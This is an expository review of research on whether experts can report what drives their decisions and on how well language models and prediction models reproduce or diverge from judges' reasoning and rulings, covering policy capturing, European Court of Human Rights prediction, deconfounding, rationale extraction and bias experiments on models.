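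The study also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim about onlookers. New participants saw all of another person's choices and earned money for working out how that person had made them. On average, these onlookers described the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. So the choosers were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour, although they could have relied on private knowledge about themselves that didn't come from observing their own thinking.

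About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But even excluding them, the average correlations for homes were 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

These conditions favoured self-knowledge. The participants knew in advance that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they gave their reports soon afterwards. The attributes, such as kitchen size, were all listed, and none was embarrassing to care about. The study is therefore good evidence that people can report how much weight they gave to listed, acceptable cues. It is much weaker evidence that they can report influences such as a defendant's likeability, which no one would list and which a judge would prefer not to have.

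Farber (2026), a student thesis, found much less apparent self-knowledge among 471 people choosing food. Only 12.9% made choices that favoured the attributes they ranked highest. But participants made only 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, compared with 100 choices in the study of homes and films. The smaller amount of data may explain some of the difference.

Experts who know how much weight they give each factor may still have formed the principle behind those weights after making their decisions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers a series of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected both the philosophers' verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. Some of them were apparently adjusting their principles to fit verdicts they had just given. A developer who asks experts for their principles after a set of cases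 could therefore get different answers depending on the order of the cases.

### When the gap comes from the measurement

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two estimates of an expert's policy, one that a statistician infers from the expert's decisions and one that the expert describes. Either estimate can be wrong, but researchers usually treat the statistician's as the truth and any difference as the expert's mistake.

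Random error alone can make a good self-report look poor. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between what experts say and what they do is 0.8, but the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the fitted weights 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.44. The stockbrokers' correlation of 0.34 could therefore reflect fairly good self-knowledge, but nobody can tell without knowing how reliable those measures were.

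Correlated cues cause a different problem. Harries and colleagues give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable, because patients who have one often have the other. Researchers often invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, which makes separate weights easier to estimate. If the doctor switches between the two cues, the regression will give each a moderate weight, but the doctor will truthfully rate both as very important. Reilly and Doherty found closer agreement between stated and captured weights when the cases kept the natural relationships between cues. But if cues almost always occur together, as they may in court records, regression can't reliably estimate a separate weight for each.

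A cue can also look unimportant because it hardly varies. The loan officer's equation takes off 10 points for each missed payment. If applicants typically differ by two missed payments, the cue moves their scores by about 20 points. If nearly every applicant in the sample has a clean record, the cue explains almost none of the differences in scores. A statistician who measures importance by what a cue explains will then correctly rank it near the bottom, while the officer will correctly rank it near the top because each missed payment still takes off 10 points. The same problem can affect any comparison of two sets of weights, including the cosine scores researchers use to compare language models with institutions.

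Some of the disagreement is about the word "importance". An expert may take it to mean how well a cue predicts the truth, how much it moves the expert's own judgments, or how much it ought to matter. Magistrates who rank the seriousness of the offence first may be reporting what the Bail Act tells them to consider. Their rankings would then be accurate statements of the law and might be useful to a developer who wants a model to apply it, but they would be poor evidence of what moved the magistrates.

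These problems weaken the evidence from policy-capturing studies that experts lack self-knowledge, but they don't explain the results of the experiments with judges. In the war crimes appeal, Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the defendant and counted votes, so their result didn't depend on fitted weights or on what anyone meant by importance. Researchers could test self-knowledge in a similar way by asking experts what they would have done if one fact had been different. A magistrate might say, for instance, that she would have refused bail even if the prosecution had not opposed it. That is a claim about what moved her decision, and researchers can check it by giving similar magistrates the same case with and without the prosecution's objection.

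## Models built from experts' rules and models built from their decisions

Developers can also test the value of an expert's own account by building one system from what the expert says and another from past cases, then comparing the two. The first method is *rule elicitation*, in which someone interviews the expert and writes down the answers as if-then rules. The second is *rule induction*, in which a program looks for rules that fit cases with known answers.

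### Rules for diseased soybeans

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tried both methods for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules with a plant pathologist, had a program derive another set from a few hundred diagnosed plants, and tested both on 340 new plants. The program's rules ranked the correct disease first for more than 97% of the plants, and the expert's rules for about 72%.

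A rule's diagnosis counted as "correct" here if it matched an expert's. Bloedorn and Edwards (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, re-examine the data and score the rules against a column headed "Expert Diagnosis". The comparison therefore shows which rules better reproduced experts' diagnoses, not which better detected disease. If the experts regularly mistook one fungus for another, the induced rules would have repeated the mistake and been marked correct.

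Clerical errors may explain some of the gap. The expert's printed rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test plants with that disease had above-normal rainfall, so someone probably reversed a sign. The expert's rule for a leaf disease also contradicted the induced rule about rainfall. But only 20 of the 340 plants had these two diseases, so such errors could explain only about 6 percentage points of the roughly 25-point gap.

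In the re-analysis, the expert's rules produced 1,136 diagnoses for the 340 plants, more than three per plant. The diagnoses usually included the correct disease, but the rules failed to exclude others. This is what one would expect from an expert who can list the signs of each disease but leaves out whatever they use to tell similar diseases apart. The evidence is only suggestive, because Edwards could not reproduce the original results and the surviving data may differ from the data that Michalski and Chilausky used.

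### Why a copy can beat the original

A system built from an expert's decisions can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used policy capturing to fit an equation to the ratings of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic using eleven scores from a personality test. All the patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but Goldberg fitted the equations only to the ratings. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions correlated 0.31.

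The equations did better because they were consistent. Suppose a psychologist usually gives a certain set of scores a 7, but gives it a 6 when tired and an 8 when distracted. These swings have nothing to do with the patient, so they tend to make the ratings less accurate. An equation fitted to hundreds of ratings largely averages out the swings and gives a 7 every time. It also loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

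The lens model shows how large the gain and the loss are. The equation's accuracy is G × Rₑ, and subtracting the psychologist's own accuracy gives the equation's advantage:

Δ = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's consistency therefore added about 0.07 to the correlation and the lost skill subtracted about 0.045, leaving the model with an advantage of just under 0.03.

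If noise explains the equation's advantage, that advantage should shrink when the judge is less noisy. Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which cancels most of the noise in the individual ratings. The averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the 0.33 for the equation fitted to those averages.

An equation of this kind keeps the expert's consistent mistakes, such as always reading too much into one score. A simple formula that earlier research had derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44, better than any of the psychologists or their equations. Goldberg therefore recommended copying experts only where nobody has reliable data on outcomes, as is the case in much of law.

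The expert's exact weights may not matter much either. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* defends formulas that give every cue the same weight. If such formulas work well, much of an equation's success may come from using sensible cues consistently. The equation's better performance than the expert would then be weak evidence that it has captured the expert's special judgment.

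Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect among judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. One of their models learned only to predict which defendants judges would release. They estimated that following its predictions would have led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' own decisions, with the same share of defendants released. The judges had seen things the model had not, such as how defendants behaved in court. If those details had mostly been useful, ignoring them should have made the decisions worse, so on balance they seem to have acted as noise. However, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and some details may have helped in individual cases.

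A model trained on an expert's decisions picks up influences that recur and are recorded in the data. It averages out most of the rest, so it doesn't match everything that moves the expert.

### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

For appeals, researchers usually test whether a model can predict the ruling. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model on the text of 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated people's rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. The model predicted the result with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

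Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, quotes the hope of Aletras and colleagues that predictive models could "unveil patterns driving judicial decisions". The description of the facts was the most useful part of the judgments for prediction. Aletras and colleagues considered this consistent with the legal realist view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case.

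But a formalist would also expect facts to predict rulings. For example, if a judge strictly applies the 15-day deadline, a model given only the filing date can predict every dismissal for lateness. When the same rule applies to every case, only differences in the facts can distinguish one ruling from another.

Critics also questioned the accuracy. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reports that they objected to the small sample and found lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to larger datasets. A later neural network trained on about 11,000 cases reached about 82% accuracy. In another experiment, a model given only the judges' surnames reached 65%, possibly because different judges decide differently or because they hear different kinds of cases.

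A high score can also be less impressive than it looks. The US Supreme Court mostly takes cases that it has some reason to reverse, and Zambrano notes that always predicting a win for the party who appealed is right nearly 68% of the time. A well-known model trained on 28,000 of the court's cases did only slightly better, at about 70%.

### Facts that courts write after deciding

The most serious problem with the Strasbourg studies is that their "facts" come from a section of the judgment itself. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft this section during the proceedings but do not finalise it until the court has reached its decision.

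Suppose a man spends 14 months in custody awaiting trial. A drafter who knows the court found a violation might write that the man stayed in custody "despite five requests for release". If the court found no violation, the drafter might instead mention that investigators were waiting for evidence from abroad. Both accounts could be true. A model could then predict the ruling from the drafter's choice of details, even though the drafter made that choice after the decision and it could not have influenced the ruling.

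France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, provides an extreme example. Models have predicted its rulings with 97% to 99% accuracy. Zambrano points out that the court introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the earlier ruling. A model can therefore predict nearly every ruling by detecting which of the two phrases appears.

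The field has had this problem from the start. In 1957 the political scientist Fred Kort tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions without relying on the court's reasoning. As Eliot quotes him, he used only the facts that the justices had emphasised in their opinions. But judges justify a result partly through what they emphasise, so Kort still relied on some of their reasoning.

In *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) argues that models that use such facts aren't predicting anything, and that adding explanations to them only explains "non-predictions". Genuine forecasting uses documents from before the decision, such as the original complaint. Santosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found forecasting from such documents harder.

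The objection undermines the evidence for realism without supporting formalism. If judges choose which facts to report after they have chosen a result, the realists were right to distrust opinions. But we can't tell from a model trained on finished judgments whether the facts led to the ruling or the ruling shaped the account of the facts.

### Teaching a model to ignore the wrong clues

Even a careful account of the facts contains clues unrelated to the merits. Santosh and colleagues found many of them in a standard dataset of about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. Its builders had labelled cases as "no violation" if the court had refused to consider them, for example because the applicant had complained too late. The facts in almost all of these cases opened with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, that information was in a section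 the dataset left out. A model could therefore learn a lot about the label from the word "represented".

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) later checked the same dataset. The court had considered the complaint and found no violation in only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation". Much of what models learned from this dataset was probably how to recognise complaints that the court had turned away.

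Santosh and colleagues tried to fix this by *deconfounding* the model, or training it not to rely on misleading clues. They first used simple decision trees to find words that predicted the result. An expert on the court then sorted these words into legally relevant ones and distractions. Finally, the researchers trained a second model to detect the distractions from the main model's internal representation of a case. Alongside it, they trained the main model to predict the ruling while making the distractions as hard as possible to detect. They did the same for the length of the text and the country that the complaint was against.

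They then compared the passages that most influenced the model with passages that legal experts had marked as important. The deconfounded models consistently matched the experts better than models trained only to predict. This is good evidence that a developer can move a model toward experts' reasons without paying experts to mark up thousands of cases.

It also shows how the choice of target affects training. Santosh and colleagues treat the country as a distraction, on the grounds that judges do not rule against a state because of its identity. The law does require this of judges, but whether they all comply is an empirical question. If some judges are harder on certain governments, deconfounding removes a factor that drives their decisions. A developer who wants a model to apply the law would welcome that, but one who wants to forecast rulings or detect bias would not.

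### Whether models rely on the facts that courts cite

*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) tested how closely an ordinary prediction model follows the court's stated reasons. The model predicted, for each article of the human rights convention, whether the applicant had claimed a violation and, if so, whether the court had found one. The researchers estimated how much each paragraph of the facts influenced the model and checked whether the court had cited the most influential paragraphs in its reasoning.

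The parts of the text that influenced the model's predictions mostly did not match the court's citations. One method for measuring influence starts with a blank text, gradually fills in the real one, and adds up how much each word shifts the prediction. Another identifies the paragraphs that led the model to choose its answer over a particular alternative. The correlations between these measures and the court's citations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect match.

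In a second test, Staliūnaitė and colleagues removed information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case. The model predicted about as well as before, and sometimes better. The researchers conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The correlations alone don't prove this. A court may cite a paragraph only for background, and methods for measuring how much a model relies on a passage are imperfect. Both problems would lower the correlation even if the model read cases as a lawyer does. Experts also disagree about which passages matter, so no model could match them all. The second test removed less legal information than it might seem, because the researchers recorded only whether a concept came up in a case, not whether it counted for or against the applicant.

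When an applicant had claimed a violation and the court had rejected the claim, the model predicted this outcome correctly in only 87 of 842 instances. It usually predicted that the applicant had never made the claim. The model was fairly good at recognising what a case was about but poor at deciding whether a claim should fail, which is a large part of a judge's job.

### Explanations that only the model would accept

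An explanation can be faithful to a model and still useless to a lawyer. Namazov and colleagues showed this with two programs that extract *rationales*, the fragments of text that supposedly explain a prediction. They built a cleaner dataset of Strasbourg cases, trained a model to predict violations, and scored the rationales for faithfulness with two automatic measures.

*Sufficiency* measures how much of the model's confidence remains when it is given only the rationale. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far its confidence falls when it is given everything except the rationale. Suppose a model is 90% confident of a violation when given the whole case. If it is still 85% confident with the rationale alone, and only 40% confident without it, the model probably relied on the rationale.

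One program, MaRC, searches for a small set of fragments that preserves the prediction. On scales adjusted so that a blank text scores zero for sufficiency, MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random fragments. The other, ISR, chooses among several ways of scoring words. It did well on comprehensiveness (0.62) but barely better than random on sufficiency (0.28).

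A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases in which the court had found a violation. The expert found that the fragments in seven of MaRC's ten rationales and nine of ISR's ten neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to establish one. Many fragments were barely intelligible, including "stated that, based" and bits of dates and paragraph numbers. A second lawyer, marking up the same cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs that told the story in order.

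The faithfulness scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an expert would find an explanation plausible. Conversely, if a developer had a language model turn the fragments into elegant legal prose, lawyers might find the result convincing even though the prediction still depended on a scrap of a date. Medvedeva warns of explanations that are "persuasive but legally empty". The fragments are more useful to an auditor than the prose because they at least show that something is wrong.

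They don't show exactly what is wrong, though. The programs look for short fragments, so they may have split passages that the model used as a whole. The two automatic measures also disagreed with a third test about which program was more faithful, and ten cases and one reader make a small sample. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues avoided splitting passages by comparing whole paragraphs, and they too found little overlap with the reasons in judgments.

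### A model for each judge

All these Strasbourg models treat the court as a single decision maker. Zambrano instead built separate models for 13 French appeal judges who decide where children live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for them to consider but does not specify how much weight each should get. The data cover 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Because French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, Zambrano replaced the names with code words.

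A language model turned each judgment into a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for and whether they lived near the school. Simpler models then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano scored them with *macro-F1*, which measures how well a model finds the cases with each outcome without wrongly predicting that outcome in other cases, and counts all three outcomes equally. A model that always predicted the mother would be right 67% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 27%.

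The best judge-specific model scored 92.85%, while the best general model, trained on thousands of rulings by other judges, scored 82.63%. Zambrano presents the results as support for realism, reasoning that if judges simply applied the law, it would not matter whose rulings a model learned from.

Those two numbers can't be fairly compared. The 92.85% comes from one judge's model on 63 rulings, so one more mistake would change the score noticeably. The 82.63% comes from a different algorithm on 2,376 rulings by other judges. When Zambrano changed the balance of outcomes in the training data, the same judge's model fell to 86.54%, and the general model scored higher on that judge's cases, at 88.59%.

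The fairer test is to run both models on the same judge's cases with the same algorithm. The judge's own model did better for all 13 judges with one algorithm, by an average of about five points, and for nine of the 13 with each of the other two. The difference looks real, but the judge's personal way of deciding is not the only possible explanation.

Some of the advantage of the judges' own models over the general model may arise because many of the children are siblings. The test sets contain almost exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child and not by family. A judge's own model may then have trained on the ruling for a child's brother or sister, who will usually have gone to the same parent. The general model was not trained on siblings' rulings from these judges. Splitting the data by family would show how much of the advantage remains.

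Most of the judges also sat in one court, while the general model learned from courts all over France, so the effects of local habits, lawyers or population could look like a judge's personal style. The lists of facts come from finished judgments and may reflect how each judge presents a case, just as the Strasbourg court's lists reflect its drafting.

The judges' patterns were also less distinctive than Zambrano suggests. With one algorithm, the model of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.14% on the rulings of a judge on the island of Réunion, whose own model scored only 84.68%. A purely personal pattern would not carry over so well, although such results are more likely with small test sets.

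The factors the models relied on also fit formalism better than one might expect. The parents' requests and the child's preferences mattered most, and leaving them out cut one general model's score from 0.79 to 0.61. Some of this effect comes from the law limiting the judge's options, since French courts may not go beyond what the parties ask for. Leaving out abuse, neglect and similar facts made almost no difference. But only about 7% of the rulings recorded abuse by the father, so it could be decisive in those cases and still hardly affect the overall score.

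The study is therefore reasonable evidence for the modest realist claim that legal rules alone don't settle these cases, but it isn't evidence that the judges rely on extralegal factors. One judge may care more than another about the distance to school, and both may be using the discretion the law gives them.

A model that perfectly predicts one judge's decisions still may not be the one to use for making decisions. In Goldberg's study, the average of many experts' judgments was more accurate than the model of a typical expert. If that holds for custody cases, a family would do better with a model that combined many judges' decisions, even though it would be worse at predicting what their own judge would do.

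## Language models given the same cases as judges

Zambrano's models learned from custody rulings, so they could reflect whatever influenced the judges. A general-purpose language model learns from all kinds of text and isn't trained to imitate a particular court. Researchers can still give it the file that judges read in an experiment, change the precedent or the defendant, and see whether its decision changes.

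### Two experiments repeated with models

In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o, like the law students but unlike the judges, followed precedent in the war crimes appeal and ignored the defendant's likeability. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes some of the prompts Posner and Saran used to try to make it behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

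The failed prediction is weak evidence of a flaw specific to models, because law professors made the same mistake about the judges. The contrast over precedent is better supported than the one over sympathy, because in the later experiment with 299 judges the effect of sympathy shrank, while the effect of precedent stayed small.

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, uses the car accident case from Klerman and Spamann. The judge sits in Wyoming or South Dakota and must choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, one of which caps damages. Wyoming uses the fixed place-of-accident rule and South Dakota the looser standard, which here points to the state where both parties live. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached the correct result every time, while 52% of the judges did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, also made no errors, but some other models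 did.

A decision counts as "correct" here if it follows what the law appears to require on a straightforward reading, and as an error otherwise. Posner and Saran took this definition from Klerman and Spamann. They concede that it may be unfair to judges who were given the looser standard, because some of them may have been using the discretion that standard allowed. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the fixed rule, but that difference could be due to chance.

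The judges' 52% may partly reflect the generosity to accident victims that Klerman and Spamann found. The judges could either cap the damages or leave them uncapped, and if each answer was correct in about half of the versions, a judge who never capped them would have been right about half the time.

GPT-5's perfect score comes from a single dispute with a fairly definite answer. Repeated runs show that the model is consistent on that dispute, but they are little evidence of how often it would be right on other legal questions. Judges may also do better in court than they did working alone for 50 minutes, since they can hand a technical question like this to a law clerk.

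### Why models might follow the law so closely

Posner offered an explanation in the April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School covered. He calls the gap between how judges justify rulings and how they reach them the "paradox of the official story". A model that has learned well from published opinions will sound like a judge but decide like someone who believes everything judges write. This would also explain why GPT-4o resembled law students, who learn law largely by reading opinions and haven't decided any cases.

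But besides opinions, the text that models learn from very likely includes the realists' books, the parole study and plenty of other work on how judges stray from the law. GPT-4o had probably learned some of this too, yet it didn't apply it even when Posner and Saran asked for a prediction. Perhaps opinions outnumber the other writing about judges. The model may also have treated the task as calling for a legal answer, since the appeal file posed a question of law.

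*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the best test of this second possibility. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed fair. The models largely ignored fairness when prompted to follow the law, and they disregarded the law when prompted to decide by what was just.

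These models could evidently decide either way, and which way they decided depended on the instruction. That counts against the claim in Posner and Saran's summary of *Judge AI* that formalism is "deeply embedded" in GPT-4o's architecture. Claude drafted that summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.

Instructions can't be the whole explanation. Katz and Zamir also told models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or asked them to predict what judges would decide. Both prompts made the models somewhat less formalist, but still far more rigid than people. If the models had only been following the wording of the task, those prompts should have made a bigger difference. The few studies so far fit a combination of the two explanations, in which models learn from legal texts to apply the law strictly and the prompt determines whether they do so.

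Outside court, models seem less literal. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives the example of an apartment owner who bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. People consider both when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, and earlier studies found that models' answers correlated very highly with people's.

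Safety training might also have contributed. Developers train models to avoid prejudice, which could have led GPT-4o to discount a defendant's nationality and manner. Safety training doesn't explain why precedent had such a strong effect, and outsiders can't test its role directly because OpenAI hasn't released a version of GPT-4o without it.

GPT-4o may also have recognised the experiment, which Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found in early trials that models had memorised court cases, especially famous ones. But if GPT-4o had simply recalled the real tribunal's decision, it would have given the same answer whichever precedent was in the file. Katz and Zamir also found formalism across six experiments, so recognising one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern. Researchers could check by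 testing the model on a new case with the same structure but different names, facts and law.

### Influences that the replications did not test

Other factors outside the law may still affect GPT-4o's judgments, even though the general's likeability did not. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked it to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. They varied whether the incriminating evidence came before or after the evidence of innocence. In an earlier study, Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last.

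The order of the evidence also had a robust effect on GPT-4o. The effect was smaller but still present in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Bessis and colleagues tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or explicit reasons, and none reliably removed it. This result doesn't follow from Posner's explanation, because judges don't write in their opinions that a fact counts for more when they read it last.

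Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 on short stories that differed in one detail. (This is not the Liu who studied reason-writing by Chinese judges.) In one story, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it undamaged or breaks it. The damage is not evidence about the student's character, but people rate her about half a point more moral on a nine-point scale when the iPad is broken. The models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher in that case.

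In an employment discrimination case, people award about three times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, and the other four models awarded roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as much. Some of this difference could be sensible, since employees of a prestigious firm may have lost higher pay. The models did better than people in a story about an expert witness, because the prestige of the witness's university affected the models' answers much less.

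Liu also found that the models did not share people's tendency to think less of a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy. Safety training could explain this. But several models refused to answer, and only the two versions of ChatGPT 5 rated the victim both with and without the earlier consent. Both gave her the maximum score of 9 each time, so they could not have rated her higher when she had never consented. The study used one story for each bias and ten runs for each version, so it is better evidence that models have such biases than of how large the biases are.

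Some legal questions have no rule that a formalist could apply. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* asked 26 models and 500 people 25 such questions, including how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be and how long a traffic stop should take. It asked about half of the people for the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one, to test whether the models' answers leaned towards the ideal.

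The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. Sometimes the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers call these patterns suggestive, and they compared the models with ordinary people, not judges. Still, a model that applied every written rule exactly could show such a leaning in any case that depends on what is reasonable.

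The quality of the lawyers matters too. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports a study of real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the US in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or set-ups decided the cases in 24,000 trials. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if advocacy made no difference.

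In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time. These results suggest that models don't simply find the legally correct answer whatever the parties argue. But judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, and Suttle points out that nobody knows whether the same arguments would sway human judges less.

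Developers can also make a model's verdicts depend on who the defendant is by giving the model a different role. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, play American jurors with assigned backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants from an opposite background and more lenient on those who shared theirs. An emotional statement by the defendant left most verdicts unchanged, and for 15 of the 20 models it made the average verdict slightly harsher.

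GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the jurors' profiles and the defendants' statements, partly from common stereotypes, so the models may have been acting out stereotypes that another model supplied. The statements also contained claims about what happened, which a juror may properly weigh. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about the effect of sympathy alone, but it suggests that a model's indifference to the defendant depends on the role it is assigned.

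### Results from newer models

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives. One alternative applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds that the law didn't support. The researchers checked which of the three was closest to the outcome the model reached.

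On 128 cases, GPT-5.6's answers were closest to the court's judgment 94% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 91%, Grok 4.6's 90% and Claude Sonnet 5's 84%. Of these models' 53 misses, 39 were closest to the mechanical judgment. Three *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, missed more often, and their misses tended towards unsupported grounds instead.

The newer commercial models usually reach an outcome close to the court's, but when they don't, they still lean towards formalism. The contrast between models and judges may therefore be much sharper in the war crimes appeal than in ordinary criminal cases. Tu and colleagues withheld the outcomes and changed people's names, although a model might still have recognised some of the cases. They also supplied the relevant statutes and comparable precedents. They did not change one fact at a time, so their results show how often the outcomes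 matched but not what influenced the models' decisions.

Models' votes in US Supreme Court cases are another reason to doubt that they share one neutral reading of the law. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how 40 models said they would have voted in 1,749 cases, and places models and justices on the same ideological scale. GPT-5.4 Mini and a few others were near the centre, while the most liberal models were more liberal than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson.

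The models' votes varied more than they should have if every model simply applied the same law. But the most liberal models were small ones, such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers may reflect a poor grasp of the cases. A position on the scale also doesn't show that politics caused the votes, because justices and models can disagree about how to interpret a statute for legal reasons that happen to match political divisions.

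### How lawyers grade the reasoning

A model can reach the right result with a poor argument, so some researchers have asked people with legal training to read what models write. The harshest grades come from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which GPT-4.1, Claude and a Polish model called Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 identified details such as dates and parties with more than 97% accuracy, but the models averaged below 40% on substantive analysis. One comment from the judges who read GPT-4.1's ruling was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and they found that it had invented a problem that was not in the case.

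GPT-5.4 did considerably better on a different task in 2026. Raina and colleagues gave it the facts of 22 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict the ruling. The court reasons about such cases in four steps: whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's treatment of each step with the court's.

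With only basic instructions, GPT-5.4 included 96% of the steps, and the students rated the thoroughness of those steps at 3.95 out of 5 on average. The rating rose to 4.45 when the prompt included an expert's description of the four steps. Raina and colleagues call the assessments complete but shallow, which seems a little harsh given these scores, although the facts the model cited overlapped only moderately with those the court cited.

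Better reasoning did not come with more accurate predictions. Accuracy was 82% with the basic instructions and 77% with the expert's, a difference of one case, and always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. The sample is too small to show that reasoning and accuracy are unrelated, but it gives developers no reason to use one as a measure of the other. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same work consistently, but their grades agreed only weakly with the students', so they could not replace the students as graders.

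High grades also reveal little about what produced the prediction. With basic instructions, GPT-5.4 generated about 1,700 tokens (fragments of text) of hidden reasoning before writing an answer of about 1,300 tokens. OpenAI provides at most a short summary of this reasoning, and half the time the summary was empty. The students could therefore grade the assessment as a legal argument, but they could not tell whether it described how the model had reached its prediction.

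### Whether the models or the judges decide better

Posner asked the audience at the lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The summary of *Judge AI* argues similarly that if experienced judges are better at their job than students, a model that decides like a student has an important limitation. But judges could be better overall because they are good at assessing witnesses or running a trial, and still be worse than students at setting aside their dislike of a defendant. The experiments measured what moved each group's decisions but had no independent measure of whose were better.

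Some departures from the law are easier to call wise than others. A judge who spares a remorseful general may be correcting a sentence that seems too harsh. But Posner reports that judges in the car accident case sometimes made plain factual or legal mistakes, and nobody would want a model to copy those.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so any severity or leniency that the judges share counts as correct.

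Less variation means similar offenders get similar sentences, which is usually fairer. But a court system using one model would repeat the model's mistakes in every similar case, without the disagreements between judges that now help lawyers and higher courts notice mistakes.

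## Scoring a language model against an institution's past decisions

Changing one fact in a case file can show whether that fact affects a model's decision, but a bank or court that wants a model to decide cases the way it does needs to compare the influence of many facts at once. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett use policy capturing to estimate how much weight each fact carries in the institution's decisions and in the model's. They then calculate a single score for how similar the two sets of weights are.

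### From case files to a score

The researchers first turn each case into a list of cues, such as whether the proceedings took too long or whether the defendant had a lawyer. They rescale the cues so that their weights are comparable.

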